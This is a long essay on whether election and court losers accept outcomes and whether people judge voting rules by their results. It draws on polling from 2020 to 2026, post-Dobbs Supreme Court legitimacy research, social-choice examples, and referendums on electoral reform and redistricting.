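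The best-known study of the gap between winners and losers is the book *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and three colleagues. It uses survey data from 1999 and 2000 to compare 18 older democracies with 15 post-communist countries, according to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Losers scored lower than winners on every kind of political support, including belief in the core principles of democracy, so their discontent wasn't only about the new government.

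This kind of comparison can't show that losing caused the discontent, since people who already dislike the system may vote for parties that rarely win office. The Netherlands, Norway and Iceland allow a stricter test because voters there may not know for weeks after an election which parties will govern. Researchers compared people's satisfaction with democracy just before and just after they could learn who would govern, and detected no effect of winning or losing.

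Those three countries usually have coalition governments, which may be part of the reason. Where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, a party that does badly still has a voice in parliament and may even join the government, so its supporters lose less. Anderson and his colleagues argued that institutions like these shape how losers feel about democracy. Farrer and Zingher (2018) found that the argument holds up well in Western Europe, but that electoral rules have a weaker and less consistent effect elsewhere. The difference between majoritarian and proportional systems became pronounced only in long-established democracies. Perhaps losers need to see power shared a few times before they believe in it. The gap between winners and losers may also be small because winners are less pleased when they have to share power.

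### American elections since 2020

In the United States, Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in 2020, Trump beat Kamala Harris in 2024, and the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026. After each vote, the Pew Research Center asked voters whether the elections had been run well nationwide and whether they were confident in the count of mail ballots. The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from Pew's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024), and those for 2026 from a local news report, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

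| Election | Winning side | Democratic voters: elections run well | Republican voters: elections run well | Democratic voters: confident in mail count | Republican voters: confident in mail count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Democrats | 94% | 21% | 95% | 19% |
| 2024 | Republicans | 84% | 93% | 78% | 72% |
| 2026 | Democrats | 97% | 63% | 94% | 44% |

The winning side was more satisfied than the losing side with how the country had run its elections, by 73 points in 2020, 9 in 2024 and 34 in 2026. Among Trump's voters, satisfaction rose from 21% after his defeat in 2020 to 93% after his victory in 2024. In 2026, only 63% of those who voted for Republican House candidates were satisfied.

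Many states expanded voting by mail during the pandemic in 2020, so a Republican might reasonably have trusted that election less than the one in 2024. But Trump voters' confidence in the count of in-person ballots also rose by 30 points between 2020 and 2024, to 94%, even though the pandemic had changed in-person voting much less.

Losing only partly explains how voters judge an election. Harris lost in 2024, but 84% of her voters still thought the country had run the election well. Trump had challenged the 2020 result, whereas Harris conceded, so the losers' judgments may depend heavily on what their candidate tells them. In the 2022 midterms, Republicans won a majority in the House, yet Democratic voters were 43 points more likely than Republican voters to say that the elections had gone well.

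Surveys taken before and after elections suggest that winning raises confidence more than losing lowers it. In October 2024, 57% of Trump's supporters expected the election to be run well, and afterwards 93% said it had been. Among Harris's supporters, the share fell only from 90% to 84%. The States United Democracy Center's *Survey* questioned the same 1,222 people before and after the 2026 midterms. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

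Many voters were suspicious before anyone had lost. In July 2026, 58% of Democrats expected fair and accurate midterms, down from 81% in 2022 (Pew Research Center, *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections fairness and accuracy*, 2026). In late October, two-thirds of Republicans expected enough fraud to determine who controlled Congress (YouGov, *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud*, 2026). These fears seem to persist only among voters whose side loses.

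In 2026, 94% of voters thought their own community had run its elections well, and 83% thought the country as a whole had. Van Green (2026) reports in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* that 81% of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident in the count of their own vote. Voters can watch the staff at their own polling place, but they depend on journalists and politicians for news of voting elsewhere. Losers may therefore be judging a distant procedure that they know mainly from their own side's account.

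We can't learn much about repeated losing from American voters, because both parties win often. A group that never wins would have more reason to doubt the system, since elections appeal to the losing side partly because it could win the next one.

### The Supreme Court after *Dobbs*

Court rulings also create winners and losers, yet for years Americans of both parties respected the Supreme Court. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *‘Politicians in Robes’* (2024) describes research by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky and colleagues, who used 18 national surveys going back to 2005. They found that party had only a weak effect on views of the Court's legitimacy until 2022. That June, the Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. Afterwards, Democrats and supporters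 of abortion access thought much less of the Court, while Republicans and opponents of abortion thought highly of it.

The division has lasted. The share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch fell from 58% in 2020 to 23% in September 2026, according to Gallup (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). The Supreme Court's approval rating fell to 33% in July, the lowest in Gallup's 26-year series (Jones, 2026, *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*). A September poll by Marquette Law School put approval higher, at 43%, perhaps because it reports no answers other than approval or disapproval. In that poll, 71% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats approved of the Court (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*).

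Republicans have also become less enthusiastic about the Court. Their approval in the Marquette polls was 84% in early 2025, and its largest drop between two surveys, from 78% to 70%, came between January and April 2026. The Court ruled against Trump's global tariffs in February, but the drop is weak evidence that the ruling lowered approval, because approval was back at 76% by May and samples of one party in a poll of about a thousand people are small. Democrats' opinion of the Court hardly changed when Trump lost, perhaps partly because they didn't see him as losing. In September, 75% of Democrats said the Court ruled for his administration often or fairly often, compared with 46% of Republicans.

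Somin (2026), in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court*, points out that most of the Court's major recent decisions have majority support, even though views of the Court are modestly negative. This suggests that the public as a whole isn't simply judging the Court by its results. People may give more weight to one ruling they hate than to several they like.

The Court also differs from the elections because the people making the decisions changed. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) compared the Court's decisions with the public's views on the same issues and found that since 2020 the Court had become much more conservative than the public. A Democrat who trusted the Court in 2015 and distrusts it now may be reacting to different justices, or to how they were chosen, and not just to losing. These complaints are partly about procedure,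 although Democrats might have raised them less often if the new justices had been liberal.

### Approval or deep legitimacy?

Scholars of the courts distinguish specific support, which is approval of what a court is doing, from diffuse support, which is loyalty to the court as an institution. Someone can think the justices are doing a bad job and still believe the Court should keep its powers. Hampshire's hope requires diffuse support, because that kind of support is supposed to survive a loss.

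The traditional view was that one unpopular ruling does almost nothing to diffuse support. The political scientist James Gibson, who did much of the research behind this view, attributed this partly to the symbols that surround a court's decisions and remind people of its authority. His best example was *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 Supreme Court ruling that stopped a recount in Florida and made George W. Bush president. Gibson said on a University of Virginia School of Law podcast that five or six studies had all found the decision increased the Court's legitimacy, even among Democrats.

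*Dobbs* changed Gibson's mind about how safe the Supreme Court's public support was. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) compares five national surveys that asked the same three questions about diffuse support, and counts the people who gave a supportive answer to none of the three.

| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
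| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The small improvement between the last two surveys was not statistically significant, so the damage had lasted at least six months. But by 2023 people's opinions of *Dobbs* were much less closely related to their support for the Court. Support for the rule of law was the strongest predictor. Adding this and two other democratic values to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 26% to 44%. Gibson thought this might be a sign of recovery, on the theory that anger at a ruling fades and people who believe in democracy gradually return to an institution they associate with it.

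He acknowledged that his data can't confirm this, because he surveyed different people each time and had no measure of democratic values from just after the ruling. Levendusky and colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that democratic values no longer protect the Court as they once did. They also found that Democrats wanted to reduce the Court's power and make it less independent. Those are attitudes toward the institution, so the change after *Dobbs* doesn't seem to have been only a change in approval.

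It is harder to say whether diffuse support is still low, since the 2026 Gallup and Marquette figures measure trust and approval. Marquette also found that 79% of adults wanted to limit justices' terms. Only 57% disapproved of the Court, so at least a fifth of the public approve of it and still want term limits. Wanting to change an institution therefore isn't a reliable sign that someone has stopped supporting it.

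In a 1992 abortion case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor worried that overturning *Roe* under political pressure would make the Supreme Court look unprincipled. In *Dobbs*, Justice Samuel Alito dismissed that worry and argued that the Court earns its authority by interpreting the constitution correctly. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tested whether the way judges explain their decisions affects how people see them. Participants watched a video of a police chase or of a protest outside an abortion clinic, then read a court's opinion for or against the authorities. Some opinions weighed both sides evenly and others were one-sided. Agreeing with the result improved ratings of the judge's fairness four times as much as an even-handed opinion did in the first experiment, and ten times as much in the second. Even-handedness had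 no clear effect on how legitimate participants thought the courts were.

### Seeing a different process

Losers may know what a fair process requires and still not recognize that one took place. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) reports a Swedish experiment in which people imagined that politicians were about to make it easier for immigrants to stay permanently. Some participants read that the politicians had followed the public debate closely before deciding, and some also read that the politicians had explained their thinking. People who disliked the decision were much less likely to agree that the politicians had been responsive, even though they had read that this was so. The researchers found the same bias among residents in a real local dispute.

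Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) found that people tend to see open violations of democratic rules as democratic when their own side commits them. In Graham and Svolik's model, voters notice a violation but decide that policy matters more, whereas Krishnarajan's voters don't see a violation. Two people could therefore sincerely support the same rule and still never agree on when someone has broken it.

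Peter Esaiasson and Patrik Öhberg found in *The moment you decide, you divide* that politicians also judge a procedure to be fairer when they get the outcome they want, so political experience doesn't seem to remove this bias. Their finding somewhat weakens McClosky's hope that politicians could uphold the democratic creed on the public's behalf, even though they may know the rules better than voters do.

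### Complying without agreeing

Most losers still comply with the result. After the 2020 election, only slightly more than one in five Trump voters said that the country had run it well. A crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021, but the great majority of his 74 million voters did not, and many voted again in 2022 and 2024. Opponents of *Dobbs* also used lawful means to resist its effects, and in Missouri they put abortion rights to a popular vote and won.

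Compliance is therefore weak evidence that people think a procedure is fair, since they may obey only from habit, fear of punishment or lack of choice. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson note that people can obstruct a rule about internet use but can hardly escape a tax rise, so they measured acceptance by asking about attitudes instead of behaviour. Nor does criticising a procedure show that someone will resist its outcome. For example, a Republican who told Pew in 2026 that the elections had gone badly was not saying that they would resist the new Congress.

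Low trust may still matter in the long run, especially for courts. Levendusky and colleagues quote Alexander Hamilton's remark that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", so it depends on others to carry out its rulings. American voters who think they lost an election unfairly still have a reason to put up with the result, because they can try again within two years, but a permanent minority doesn't have that reason.

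## How can a dispute over values return as a dispute over procedures?

Many of the losers in these polls and studies turned against a procedure after seeing its result. People who can predict the result have a reason to object earlier, while the group is still choosing how to decide, so a dispute over values can return as a dispute over procedures. It can also return because procedures contain values of their own. Someone may reject a procedure because they think it gives the wrong people a vote, whatever result it is likely to produce.

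### Ranking rules by their results

The political scientist William Riker described institutions as "congealed tastes". His paper *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980) started from what a generation of research had found, which was that majority rule rarely has an equilibrium, meaning a policy that no majority would want to replace. Suppose three people rank three policies. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy is in force, a majority would rather have a different one.

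When preferences alone can't settle the matter, the result depends on the rules. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes a committee chairman who can get the result he prefers by choosing the order of the votes. With the three people above, a chairman who wants A puts B against C first. B wins that vote and then loses to A. If he wants C, he starts with A against B.

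Riker concluded that political scientists should study institutions as well as tastes, but he did not think institutions were independent of tastes. People who see that a rule is making them lose have a reason to try to change it. Their preferences over rules are then inherited from their preferences over the outcomes they expect those rules to produce. This is why he called institutions "unstable constants". A rule may outlast many policies, but it is safe only until enough people who dislike its results can replace it.

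### A vote on how to vote

Suppose 19 members of a town council have to choose among three policies. The table shows their opinions of the policies and how they would rank three voting rules if they cared only about the result.

| Members | Policies, best to worst | Rules, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, B | Plurality, pairwise comparison, runoff |
| 7 | B, C, A | Runoff, pairwise comparison, plurality |
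| 4 | C, B, A | Pairwise comparison, runoff, plurality |

Three respectable voting rules produce three different results from the same opinions. Under plurality, each member names a favourite and the policy with the most votes wins. A gets 8 votes, B gets 7 and C gets 4, so A wins. A runoff eliminates C and holds a second vote between A and B, which B wins 11 to 8. Pairwise comparison matches every policy against every other. C beats A 11 to 8 and B 12 to 7, so C wins.

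Agreeing on a rule first would not avoid the quarrel if the council's members know each other's opinions. They would know that plurality selects A, a runoff selects B and pairwise comparison selects C, so they would rank the rules exactly as they rank the policies. If they choose the rule by plurality, plurality wins with 8 votes against 7 for the runoff and 4 for pairwise comparison. If they use a runoff, pairwise comparison drops out and the runoff beats plurality by 11 to 8. If they use pairwise comparison, it beats plurality by 11 to 8 and the runoff by 12 to 7. Each rule wins the vote held under it, so the council would have to agree on a rule before it could choose one. A further vote on how to choose the rule would divide the members in the same way.

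No member ranks either pairwise comparison or C last, so the rule may look like a natural compromise for the same reason C does. Members willing to compromise could have settled on C at the start, and those who refuse C have the same reason to refuse the rule that leads to it.

Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give another such example with four options and four common rules, in which each rule again elects a different option and wins the vote held under it. They also show that a rule can lose its own vote. Their example uses the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With five options, a first place earns four points and a last place none. Two voters rank the options *a, b, c, d, e*, and a third ranks them *e, b, c, d, a*. Option *b* wins with 9 points to 8 for *a*. If the first voter decided alone, *a* would win.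 Two of the three voters prefer *a* to *b*, so if the group used the Borda count to choose between the two rules, it would choose to let the first voter decide alone.

Almost every rule can lose when people use it to vote on which rule to adopt. In *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, Koray (2000) proved that a rule that treats all options alike and elects any option everyone ranks first can win its own vote in every case, against every possible set of rivals, only if it is a dictatorship. Koray and Slinko found that some other rules can pass an easier test, in which a society first excludes certain rivals, such as rules that sometimes elect an option when everyone prefers another. But people then need to agree on which rules to exclude.

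All of this assumes that people care only about the result. Koray and Slinko acknowledge that some voters might object to a dictatorship even if it benefited them, and describe work by Nicolas Houy in which people judge rules on their intrinsic merits. Such voters could end the council's deadlock, provided they agreed on which rule was fairer.

### The values in a procedure

Agreement on a procedure may be hard to reach because choosing one means taking a position on questions that people dispute. The rules of any institution specify, among other things, who may decide, when, and what they may, must or must not do (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017, *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*), and few of these choices are purely technical.

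Anyone choosing a procedure has to decide whose views count, which requires judging whose interests matter and who belongs to the community. A No voter in Ireland's abortion referendum could object that those with the most at stake, the unborn, had nobody to vote on their behalf. A Yes voter could answer that an embryo has no interests of the kind a vote protects. They already disagreed about whether an embryo has such interests, so no choice of electorate is neutral between them.

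Someone also has to set the agenda. The Irish voters could keep the ban or replace it, but they couldn't choose among the laws that might follow. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, notes a similar limit in the 2000 American presidential election, when voters who wanted to back a possible winner had to choose Bush or Gore and couldn't state a position on each issue. Letting citizens put their own questions on the ballot, as Missouri does, gives more weight to self-government, while leaving the questions to legislators gives more to experience and consistency among laws.

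The threshold for a decision can determine the result. A simple majority gives equal weight to votes for and against change, whereas a supermajority favours those who prefer the existing law. In Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, Yes won 66.4% of the valid votes, about 5,800 votes short of two-thirds, so a two-thirds rule would have kept the ban. A high threshold makes sense to someone who values stability or fears what a majority might do, but less to someone who thinks the existing law is unjust.

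Some procedures also put certain rights beyond the reach of a vote. The religious minority in Cohen's example would want this protection for its day of worship. Eisgruber agrees that there are things a democracy may not justly do, such as jail innocent people, but points out that this leaves open who should decide the limits. Someone who wants judges to decide may think that judges identify rights more reliably than voters do, while someone who wants voters to decide may think that a people should govern itself above all on the most important questions.

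People choosing a procedure must also decide how much weight to give experts, such as judges. Most people would let engineers decide whether a bridge is safe, because they believe the question has an answer and engineers are more likely to know it. Letting a panel of doctors decide abortion law would mean treating it largely as a medical question. Choosing theologians or human rights lawyers would mean treating it as a different kind of question, and a person who thinks no one has special knowledge of right and wrong would object to all three panels.

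Even the way people vote involves a choice of this kind. Eisgruber observes that voters choose in secret, give no reasons, and know that one vote will almost never change the result, so they have little incentive to study the question and are free to vote for their own benefit. Jurors come from roughly the same population but are supposed to set their own interests aside. A secret ballot suits people who think a public decision should register what citizens want, but those who think it should express a judgment about justice may prefer something more like a jury.

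### Can judges protect the process without choosing values?

American constitutional lawyers have long argued about whether anyone can enforce a fair process while staying neutral about values. Parts of the Constitution are so vague that judges have to supply much of their meaning. John Hart Ely, a law professor at Harvard, wanted them to do this without imposing their own values. He set out an approach in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and developed it in his 1980 book, *Democracy and Distrust*.

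Ely thought that elected representatives should choose among contested values, since voters can remove them and unelected judges have no special insight into what Americans believe. But he thought representatives were the last people to trust with keeping political competition fair. He wanted judges to intervene when those in power block the channels of political change in order to stay there, or when everyone has a vote but a majority systematically benefits itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need. He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when a team gains an unfair advantage, "not because the 'wrong' team has scored." He argued that judges suit this role more because they are outsiders who hardly need to worry about keeping their jobs than because they are experts.

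Ely also appealed to history. Most of the Constitution concerns the structure of government, and of the eleven amendments between 1913 and 1971, five extended voting rights. Attempts to write a controversial value into the document had mostly failed. The original protections for slavery ended in civil war, and the ban on alcohol lasted fourteen years. Ely thought that judges' attempts to entrench values had been no more successful, and he saw *Roe v. Wade* as already in trouble.

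The Supreme Court did overturn *Roe* in 2022, but other evidence is less favourable to Ely. He wrote that the courts had effectively repealed any individual right to bear arms, but in 2008 the Court upheld such a right in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. He also accepted that the constitutional ban on slavery was a substantive value, and it has been in force since 1865. The ban is secure because hardly anyone now disputes it, and a voting rule may be secure for the same reason.

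Laurence Tribe, also at Harvard, replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). He pointed out that the Constitution openly protects some substantive values, including religious freedom and private property. He also argued that judges can't apply a theory like Ely's without making contested value judgments of their own. Under Ely's theory, judges should protect minorities that majorities treat badly. Burglars are an unpopular minority and the law treats them harshly, but nobody thinks courts should protect them from it. Gay sex was also a crime in many states in 1980. To decide whether gay people are more like burglars or more like members of a persecuted religion, a judge has to decide whether what they do is wrong, which can't be determined by studying the legislative process.

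Ely had anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that people may regard participation as a value, but said that shielding a particular good from politics still differs from asking how politicians make decisions. That distinction is fair, and it matches the difference between "nobody let me speak" and "they reached the wrong answer". But it doesn't show that people disagree less about process. Ely himself wrote that many of the most controversial decisions of the Supreme Court under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, concerned criminal procedure and similar questions. Tribe's argument shows that rules of process rest on values, but people may share some of those values, and then they can still agree on the rules.

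The philosopher Jeremy Waldron looked for common ground in majority rule. In Eisgruber's account of Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999), people disagree about which outcomes treat everyone with equal respect, so a society can only use a thinner idea of respect, giving each person's opinion the same weight. Eisgruber replies that this is another contested view of equal respect. Many people accept majority rule only as part of a package that also protects certain rights. A reformer who keeps the majority vote because everyone's package includes it, but drops the protections because they vary from person to person, ends up with a procedure that almost nobody wanted.

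### When procedures are easier to agree on

People will disagree about a rule because of its results only if they can predict those results. To do that, the council members needed to know how all 19 of them would vote. Koray and Slinko note that a society choosing a lasting rule can't know all the options it will later apply the rule to, and some economists hope that this ignorance makes agreement easier. But the ignorance may not last. Muthoo and Shepsle point out that people design rules before they know what will happen and, once they do know, decide whether to follow, revise or break them.

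They give an example from the House of Representatives in 1890. The Democratic minority was blocking business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, so too few members appeared to be present for the House to act. The Republican Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count them anyway. This broke the rules, but his majority supported him, and several weeks later the House formally adopted his method. By then everyone knew which party each way of counting would help.

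People may also agree more easily on a rule that will decide many issues, even if they can predict every result. Suppose the council splits the same way as before in each of 19 disputes, but the members change groups so that each is in the group of eight for eight disputes, the group of seven for seven and the group of four for four. Every member can then expect the same overall results as the others.

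| Rule | Gets first choice | Gets second choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 8 times | Never | 11 times |
| Runoff | 7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 times | 15 times | Never |

If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice *s* and a last choice 0, then over the 19 disputes plurality is worth 8 to each member, the runoff 7 + 4*s*, and pairwise comparison 4 + 15*s*. Pairwise comparison is best for everyone if *s* is above 3/11, or about 0.27, so members who value second choices this much will all want the same rule even though they disagree about every policy.

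But the members have to change places from one issue to the next. A religious minority that loses every time gains nothing from there being many issues. Some people may also care so much about one issue that they judge the rule by that issue alone. And some may put *s* close to zero because they think a compromise on a moral question is nearly as bad as defeat. Plurality is best if *s* is below 1/4, so members who value compromise differently could disagree about the rule even though they all face the same results.

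Uncertainty about results and a long list of decisions do less to resolve disagreements about the values in a procedure. Someone who believes that freedom of worship should never depend on a vote will object to the vote even if no one can predict the result. A mistake about who counts affects every decision made under the same rule. A long list does allow bargaining, though, since one side might accept simple majorities on most questions in return for a few protected rights.

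Low stakes make both kinds of disagreement less likely. Friends choosing a restaurant could work out who would benefit from a runoff, or debate whether the person paying deserves an extra vote, but it is seldom worth the trouble. If the same friends had to choose a rule for deciding abortion law, they would have good reason to do both.

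## Do people vote for electoral rules that favor their own side?

Each member of the imaginary council wanted the voting rule that would produce their preferred policy. Real voters sometimes face a similar choice in referendums on changing how they elect politicians. The results show which rule people chose but not why, and a rule that helps someone's party may also be the one they think fairest.

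### Replacing first-past-the-post

Under first-past-the-post, each district has one seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes. A party with supporters spread across the country can therefore win many votes but few seats. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the Canadian province of British Columbia have held referendums on replacing it.

| Place | Year | Proposal | Vote for change | Outcome |
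|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1992 | Some other system | 85% | Led to a binding vote |
| New Zealand | 1993 | Mixed-member proportional | 54% | Adopted |
| British Columbia | 2005 | Single transferable vote | 58% | Failed, needed 60% |
| British Columbia | 2009 | Single transferable vote | 39% | Failed |
| United Kingdom | 2011 | Alternative vote | 32% | Failed |
| British Columbia | 2018 | Proportional representation | 39% | Failed |

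In New Zealand, the Labour Party won more votes but fewer seats than the National Party in both 1978 and 1981, and small parties did even worse. In 1992, most voters wanted a different system, and about 70% of those who picked an alternative chose the mixed-member one, which adds members from party lists so that each party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes. A year later, when that system was the only alternative on the ballot, 54% voted for it. Turnout had risen from 55% to 85%, so the two electorates differed. People may also have found it easier to agree that the old rule was bad than to agree on a replacement, much as voters in Ann Arbor agreed more on principles than on how to apply them.

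Bowler and Donovan (2007), in *Reasoning about Institutional Change*, note that supporters of parties outside the government did much to pass the 1993 reform. These voters stood to gain from it, but they also had the most reason to think the old rule unfair, so their votes could reflect either self-interest or a concern for fairness.

The British vote is even harder to interpret. The Liberal Democrats, who had won 23% of the vote and 9% of the seats in 2010, wanted proportional representation. Their Conservative coalition partners would agree only to a referendum on the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates but each district still elects one member. The Conservatives campaigned against the change, and Labour was divided. Someone who wanted proportional representation could have voted No because the proposal wasn't proportional, or Yes because it was a start.

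In British Columbia's 2018 referendum on proportional representation, voters didn't all follow their parties. The New Democrats and the Greens both supported the reform and had together won about 57% of the vote in the 2017 election, but only 39% of referendum voters chose it. Turnout was lower than in the election, and New Democrat supporters may have doubted that the reform would help a large party that could sometimes win a majority alone.

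### British Columbia's 60% threshold

In 2005, British Columbians disagreed about both how to elect their legislature and how many votes it should take to change the system. A citizens' assembly had proposed the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. The reform needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the 79 districts. It failed because it won only 57.7% of the total vote, despite winning a majority in 77 districts.

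A 60% threshold makes each No vote count as much as one and a half Yes votes. Supporters of the reform could object that the existing system, which only 42% had voted to keep, would have failed the same test, and that the legislature that set the threshold came from an election in which the Liberals won 77 of 79 seats with about 58% of the vote. But an electoral system affects every later decision, so it is reasonable to want more than a narrow and perhaps temporary majority before changing it. The government had also announced the threshold before the assembly chose a system, so it had not picked the number to defeat this particular proposal.

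Both arguments are about fairness, but supporters of the reform had an obvious reason to prefer the first, and opponents had an obvious reason to prefer the second.

The province voted on the same system again in 2009, also with a 60% threshold, and support fell by 19 points. The people who would gain or lose from it had not changed that much in four years, so stable self-interest can't explain the fall. Many voters probably had no firm view of the system in 2005. In 2018, a government that supported proportional representation required only a simple majority, but the reform fell well short of that too.

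### California's commission

American states redraw their congressional districts at least once a decade, and the party that controls the process can often gain seats by gerrymandering, or drawing the lines to its own advantage. In 2010, about 61% of California voters gave the job to an independent commission. In November 2025, they passed Proposition 50, which temporarily replaced the commission's map with one designed to elect up to five more Democrats. It won 64.4% to 35.6%, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2025).

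Voters divided mainly by party on California's Proposition 50. In an October survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), reported in ABC30's *California Proposition 50 will pass, ABC News projects*, 84% of Democrats and 55% of independents supported the measure, while 89% of Republicans opposed it. In an exit poll, 96% of registered Democrats said they had voted Yes.

Few of these people had turned against the commission. In August 2025, 64% of registered voters wanted to keep it, including 66% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats (Washington Examiner, *California voters reject overturning independent redistricting commission*). Support was highest among independents, at 72% (McCormick 2025, *Gavin Newsom Has a Big Problem*). The question reminded people that voters had backed the commission in 2008 and 2010, and it asked about returning power to the legislature, not about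 a temporary map. The poll may therefore have overstated the opposition that Proposition 50 would face.

An Associated Press poll of more than 4,000 Californians, taken around the vote, found even wider support for the principle. About nine in ten voters said that a nonpartisan commission should draw each state's districts, and two-thirds opposed states redrawing their maps in response to other states (Newsday, 2025). If the poll was accurate, at least 31% of voters opposed such redrawing but voted for the measure, because two-thirds and the 64.4% who voted Yes add up to 131%. That is nearly half of Yes voters. One Yes voter, Adelaide Stone Van Gessel, told reporters that she disagreed with partisan gerrymandering but had voted for the measure anyway (NPR's *Democratic voters say California’s Prop 50 gives them a way to ‘counteract’* (2025)).

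In the same poll, about eight in ten Yes voters said they supported the measure because it was necessary to counter Republican changes in other states, and only about two in ten because it was the best way to draw maps, according to OPB's *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025). President Trump had pushed Texas, Missouri and other states to draw maps that favored Republicans.

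These voters may have put their party first, but they could also have sincerely supported the rule on the condition that the other side followed it too. Californians who cared about fair representation in the House as a whole might have thought that following the rule while Texas broke it would make the national result less fair. However, about seven in ten voters called party control of Congress very important, and they overwhelmingly supported the measure. The polls don't show how much of their support came from wanting a fair House and how much from wanting a Democratic one.

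PPIC's *Key takeaways from the Proposition 50 election* reports that in its October survey, 77% of people who planned to vote Yes said California's redistricting commission had mostly been a good thing, compared with 67% of those who planned to vote No. Yet a Yes vote meant setting the commission's map aside. Attachment to the commission therefore can't explain how the state divided, but party can. PPIC also suggests that the measure would have had a much harder time if it had ended the commission for good.

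### The redistricting contest in 2026

Four more states held votes on redistricting in 2026.

| State | Month | Question | Party the proposal would have helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | April | Let lawmakers draw a new map | Democrats | 51.7% Yes, later void |
| Missouri | November | Allow or block a new map | Republicans | 62% voted to block it |
| Maryland | November | Give lawmakers more freedom to redraw the map | Democrats | About 60% Yes |
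| Colorado | November | Restrict redistricting between censuses | Republicans | 47% Yes, needed 55% |

The Virginia amendment would have moved four seats towards the Democrats, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026). It would also have reversed an amendment Democrats had championed five years earlier, which created an independent redistricting process. This time Glenn Youngkin, a Republican former governor, defended that process as the source of the fairest maps in the country (Washington Examiner's *Virginia voters approve high-stakes redistricting referendum*).

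The state's Supreme Court then threw out the result, four to three, because of how lawmakers had proposed the amendment. Virginia's constitution requires the legislature to approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Lawmakers first approved this one on 31 October 2025, a few days before election day, when about 1.3 million people, or 40% of that year's voters, had already voted. JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment* explains that the majority held this was too late. People could all accept the requirement for an election between the two approvals and still disagree about when an election begins.

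In Colorado, the proposal would have barred redistricting between censuses unless the state Supreme Court and the independent commission that voters created in 2018 approved it. Conservative groups supported it as a way to strengthen the commission. *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions* (Stella, 2026) reports that the state Democratic Party called it a Republican attempt to "disarm Colorado". Democrats had the same partisan reason to vote No in Colorado as to vote Yes in California.

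Maryland voters approved a redistricting measure that cleared the way for Democrats to target the state's only Republican seat in 2028 (Cohen (2026), *Maryland voters approve Democratic redistricting measure to counter Trump gerrymanders*). Voters in Baltimore supported the measure although a new map could split the city among several districts and weaken its influence (Jayaraman (2026), *Baltimore voters embrace redistricting despite risk to city’s political influence*). These voters seem to have put their party's interest ahead of their city's, so "self-interest" is too simple a description of their choice.

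Missouri provides the best evidence of people voting against their own side. Trump had won the state easily in 2024, and his party's new electoral map split Kansas City to turn a Democratic seat into one that leaned Republican. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and 62% voted to block the map (Nichanian 2026, *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander*). Unless a great many Republicans stayed home, some must have voted against a map that would have helped their party. They may have thought it unfair, but they could also have disliked the president's pressure on the state or wanted to keep Kansas City together.

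Voters can also be wrong about which rules will help their side. According to a Democratic redistricting committee's memo, described in News From The States' *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026), Republicans made no net gains in the 2026 midterms in states where they had redrawn Democratic seats. In Alabama, Democrat Shomari Figures won his district with nearly 54% of the vote after the legislature had redrawn it to favor Republicans.

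### The Electoral College after 2000 and 2016

Americans choose their president through the Electoral College, in which each state has a fixed number of votes and nearly always gives them all to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate can therefore win the presidency with fewer votes nationwide than the loser, as the Republicans George W. Bush and Donald Trump did in 2000 and 2016.

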